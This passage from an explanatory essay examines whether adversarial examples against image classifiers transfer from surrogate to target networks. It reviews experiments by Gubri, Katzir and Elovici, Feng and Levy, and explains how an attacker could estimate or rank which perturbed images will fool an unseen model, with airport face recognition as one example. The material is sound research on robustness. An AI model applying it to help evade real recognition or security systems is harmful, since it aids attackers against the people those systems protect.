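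LGV allows a rough version of this test, because averaging its weights gives a single, much flatter network. Against another ResNet-50, the averaged network achieved about four fifths of the 40 separate networks' gain over the original network, but against Inception v3 it achieved only about a third. Averaging the weights changes more than flatness, so the split between flatness and variety is approximate. The results suggest that variety among the surrogate's networks matters more when the target is less like them.

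Gubri concludes in his dissertation that both the noise in training and the flatness of the loss matter for transfer, so he does not treat uncertainty as the only explanation.

### Can an attacker predict which examples will transfer?

An attacker who has only one attempt needs to know whether a particular picture will transfer, and a success rate averaged over many pictures can't tell them that. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that predicting transfer for a single picture is practically impossible. Their example is a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low.

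In one experiment, researchers trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, and used two as surrogates and 100 as targets. For each surrogate, they made 100 different adversarial versions of each of 100 images, using a version of HopSkipJump, an attack that moves along the boundary between two labels. The resulting examples lie just across the surrogate's boundary, so a small shift in the target's boundary is enough to make them fail. Transfer should be more predictable for attacks that use their whole perturbation budget.

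Katzir and Elovici paired the adversarial examples that two surrogates produced from the same picture with the same attack settings. The two examples in a pair had the same outcome in 80% of cases. Agreement fell to 27% after they excluded pairs in which neither example fooled any target. They concluded that attackers can't predict transfer by testing in their own lab.

The lower figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the surrogates agreed in every excluded case. The two percentages imply that the exclusion removed about 73% of cases. If each case is one pair of examples tested on one target, then each surrogate succeeded about 17% of the time and both succeeded in 7% of cases. If their successes were independent, both would succeed in only 3%. The experiment also compares two different altered pictures, one from each surrogate. An attacker who wants to predict whether a particular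 altered picture will transfer would test that same picture on other networks.

Another of their results suggests that this could work quite well. In an earlier experiment with one surrogate and 100 VGG-19 targets, they recorded the share of targets that each example fooled. The average share was 0.36, and its standard deviation over all 10,000 examples was 0.45, close to the largest value possible with that average. Write $q_i$ for the share of targets that example $i$ fools. The total variance of the outcomes, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, splits into differences between examples and differences between targets for the same example:

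$$\underbrace{0.36 \times 0.64}_{0.230} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q_i)}_{0.203} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[q_i(1-q_i)\big]}_{0.028}$$

Nearly all of the variance lies between examples, so most examples fooled either almost every target or almost none. An attacker who knew $q_i$ and always predicted the more likely outcome would be wrong at most 6% of the time, compared with 36% for one who always predicted failure. The attacker can't observe $q_i$, but can estimate it by training a deep ensemble and counting how many members the example fools. This count should exclude any members used to craft the example. The 6% figure may be unreliable, because Katzir and Elovici also describe near-perfect transfer as extremely rare in these data, which is hard to reconcile with such a large standard deviation.

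The prediction is much less accurate when the attacker doesn't know what kind of model the target is. On MNIST, Katzir and Elovici tested the same examples on 100 convolutional networks and on 100 random forests, which classify by combining the votes of many decision trees. On average, the examples fooled 8% of the networks and 74% of the forests. The correlation between an example's success on the two kinds of target was 0.24, so its success on one kind accounts for about 6% of the variation in its success on the other.

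Estimating $q_i$ is a use of epistemic uncertainty, but the amount of uncertainty is the wrong quantity for an attacker to look at. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the plausible targets confidently give an altered picture the same wrong label and the rest confidently give it the right one. The epistemic uncertainty is then

$$-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

Uncertainty is 0.29 bits whether 5% or 95% of the targets are fooled, so low uncertainty could mean that the attack has failed on nearly every network or that it has succeeded on nearly every one. To distinguish the two cases, the attacker needs the average probability of the true label.

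Feng and colleagues found that strong attacks produce confident agreement on the wrong answer. They tried to detect adversarial examples by rejecting the pictures a Bayesian network was most uncertain about. On a scale where random rejection scores 50% and the worst possible detector scores 12.5%, the detectors for CIFAR-10 scored between 20% and 23% against PGD. The detectors rejected unaltered pictures before adversarial ones, even though the attack was designed only to cause errors, not to lower the uncertainty.

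The uncertainty of a single surrogate also gives some indication of whether an adversarial example will transfer. Chen, Feng and colleagues measured how much a surrogate's output changes under random weight noise. In one experiment, this measure explained about 40% of the variation in success between pictures. It is less reliable for comparing whole attacks.

Many attackers can choose among several candidate examples and need only pick one that is likely to transfer. In *Transferability Ranking of Adversarial Examples* (2022), Levy and colleagues estimated, without access to the target model, how likely each example was to transfer. The highest-ranked examples succeeded much more often than randomly chosen ones. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter, or which of many perturbations to use, can therefore considerably exceed the average success rate. An attacker who must use one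 particular picture may have no version of it that is likely to transfer.
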